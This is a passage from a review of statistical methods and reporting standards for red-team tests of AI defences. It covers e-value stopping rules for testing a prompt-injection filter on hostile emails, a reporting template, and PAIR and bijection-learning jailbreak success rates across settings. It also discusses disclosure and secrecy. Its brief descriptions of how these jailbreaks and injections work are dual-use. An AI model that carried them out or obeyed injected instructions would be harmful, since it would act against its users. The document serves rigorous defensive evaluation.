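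A tester who wants to stop early can use e-values. The review explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if there is no effect, so large winnings are evidence of an effect. To test the filter, the tester uses only the emails whose results differ with and without it, as in McNemar's test. Each of these emails is equally likely to have succeeded with or without the filter if the filter does nothing, but about twice as likely to have succeeded without it if the filter halves the success rate.

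The e-value starts at 1. The tester multiplies it by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3 for each email that succeeds only without the filter, and by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 for each that succeeds only with it. After three of the first kind and one of the second, the e-value is (4/3)³ × 2/3 = 1.58. If the filter does nothing, the two factors average 1, so the e-value does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every email and declare an effect as soon as the e-value reaches 20.

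*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that a test built from such ratios is equivalent to Wald's much older sequential probability ratio test without its rule for accepting that there is no effect. The tester should therefore also set a maximum number of emails.

Early stopping saves the most emails when the filter is better than expected. At a baseline of 10%, a filter that stopped every attack would bring the e-value to 20 after 11 attacks that succeed without it, or about 110 emails. A filter that halved the rate would take about 340 emails on average. With a maximum of 432 emails, the early-stopping test would detect a halving roughly three quarters of the time, compared with 80% for a test that always uses 432. This version of the test also cannot detect a filter that makes attacks easier.

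The tester may choose the next emails after seeing earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values to test AI systems in this way, without fixing the cases or the stopping point beforehand. This keeps the false alarm rate under control, but the measured success rate applies only to the emails the tester chose, not to hostile emails in general.

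### What to report

Kaur proposes a template of 22 items for reporting tests that find no failures. Most of them suit any test of a defence, and the list below combines them with a proposal from May 2026 about attack settings:

- the attacker's goal, and whether the attacks came from a fixed set or an adaptive campaign
- the unit of a trial, and the exact numbers of trials and successes in that unit for every condition
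- the number of attempts per case, and how strongly results from the same case are correlated
- an interval based on the raw counts, and another that allows for the correlation
- the smallest effect chosen beforehand, and the power to detect it
- how often the attacker breaks a positive control, and an upper limit on how often it breaks a safe system
- results for reworded attacks and for kinds of attack that the tester had set aside
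- the success rate in every attack setting the tester tried
- the exact claim that the result supports

For the stronger attack on the 1% model, a short report could state that, with one attempt per email, 200 of 2,000 emails succeeded without the filter and 100 of 2,000 succeeded with it. The filter lowered the success rate by 5.0 percentage points, with an interval of 3.4 to 6.6 if the emails are independent. The report should add that the result applies to one attacker and to text in emails, and that the test did not cover attachments.

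Developers have often left out even the counts behind their rates. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one measured outcome with both an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful answers. None of the nine described how far the trials depended on each other. The disclosures date from 2023 to May 2025. Some of Anthropic's 2026 system cards do give the numbers of attempts and environments.

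A report can give exact counts and still omit the rate that matters. Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. There could be anywhere from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

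The version of a test can also affect whether it shows a difference between models. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used a harder version that asks for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had saturated.

### Success across attack settings

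Many attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the style of persuasion, and papers often report only the most successful one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting every setting tried, along with the best rate, the mean rate and two further measures:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate
union coverage = share of cases that at least one setting breaks

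The experiment tested PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, and bijection learning, which teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code. Each setting was run once on the same 100 requests.

| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
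| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

A reader who saw only the best rate on Llama would not know that the attack could break 43 of the 100 requests. The mean calls for more caution because it depends on which settings the researchers included. Many of the bijection settings never worked, and leaving them out would have raised the mean and lowered the sensitivity.

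Union coverage also rises simply because the attacker gets more tries. PAIR's three styles of persuasion broke 53%, 55% and 69% of requests separately and 88% together, from which Maple and colleagues conclude that the styles succeed on different requests. But three independent attempts with those success rates would break about 93%, so repeating the best style three times might have done as well as using all three. A tester can check this by giving the best setting as many attempts as all the settings had together.

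### The case against heavy requirements

Beyer and colleagues call for larger data sets but acknowledge that large tests take substantial resources. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so requiring thousands of prompts would exclude many academic researchers. Small tests can also be enough when the effect is large, and one study they cite demonstrated very high attack success with 50 cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that documentation, independent verification and checking whether a publication could help attackers also take resources.

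Beyer and colleagues reply that small, inconsistent tests only shift work to later researchers, who have to rerun older methods before comparing anything with them. As a compromise, they propose a small standard set of cases for developing ideas and a full set for headline claims. Kaur argues that developers already have most of the information the template requires. That is true of the counts and the number of attempts per case, which every tester should report. But measuring how often an attacker breaks a positive control or a safe system can take many extra runs, so it makes more sense to require those measurements only for claims that a system is safe.

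Companies also object that detailed reports could reveal trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text. In November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI could withhold information from one of its four new outside assessors for reasons including security and intellectual property.

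The numbers of attacks and successes reveal little about how a model works, so secrecy is a weak reason for withholding them. It is a stronger reason for withholding details of a filter's design, although Reuters notes that outsiders can need some of the information companies regard as secret to judge a risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options between silence and a detailed report, such as a summary or a statement that a review took place. A statement alone protects secrets but gives readers no way to judge the test.

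Outside testers can sometimes make up for limited access to a model with more queries or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that more queries or computing power helped more than access to a model's internal workings for estimating unfairness between groups, while access helped more for detecting whether a developer had substituted false answers. They did not study attack tests, so the right balance for those is unknown.

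The objection that reports can help attackers is stronger for tests of a defence than for most other tests. If the developer publishes that the office assistant's filter misses instructions in pictures, attackers will know what to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends leaving dangerous details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Reed and colleagues note that a redacted example can usually keep the information readers need. For the office assistant, the developer could publish the counts immediately, give the successful emails to an outside reviewer, and describe the weakness publicly after fixing it.
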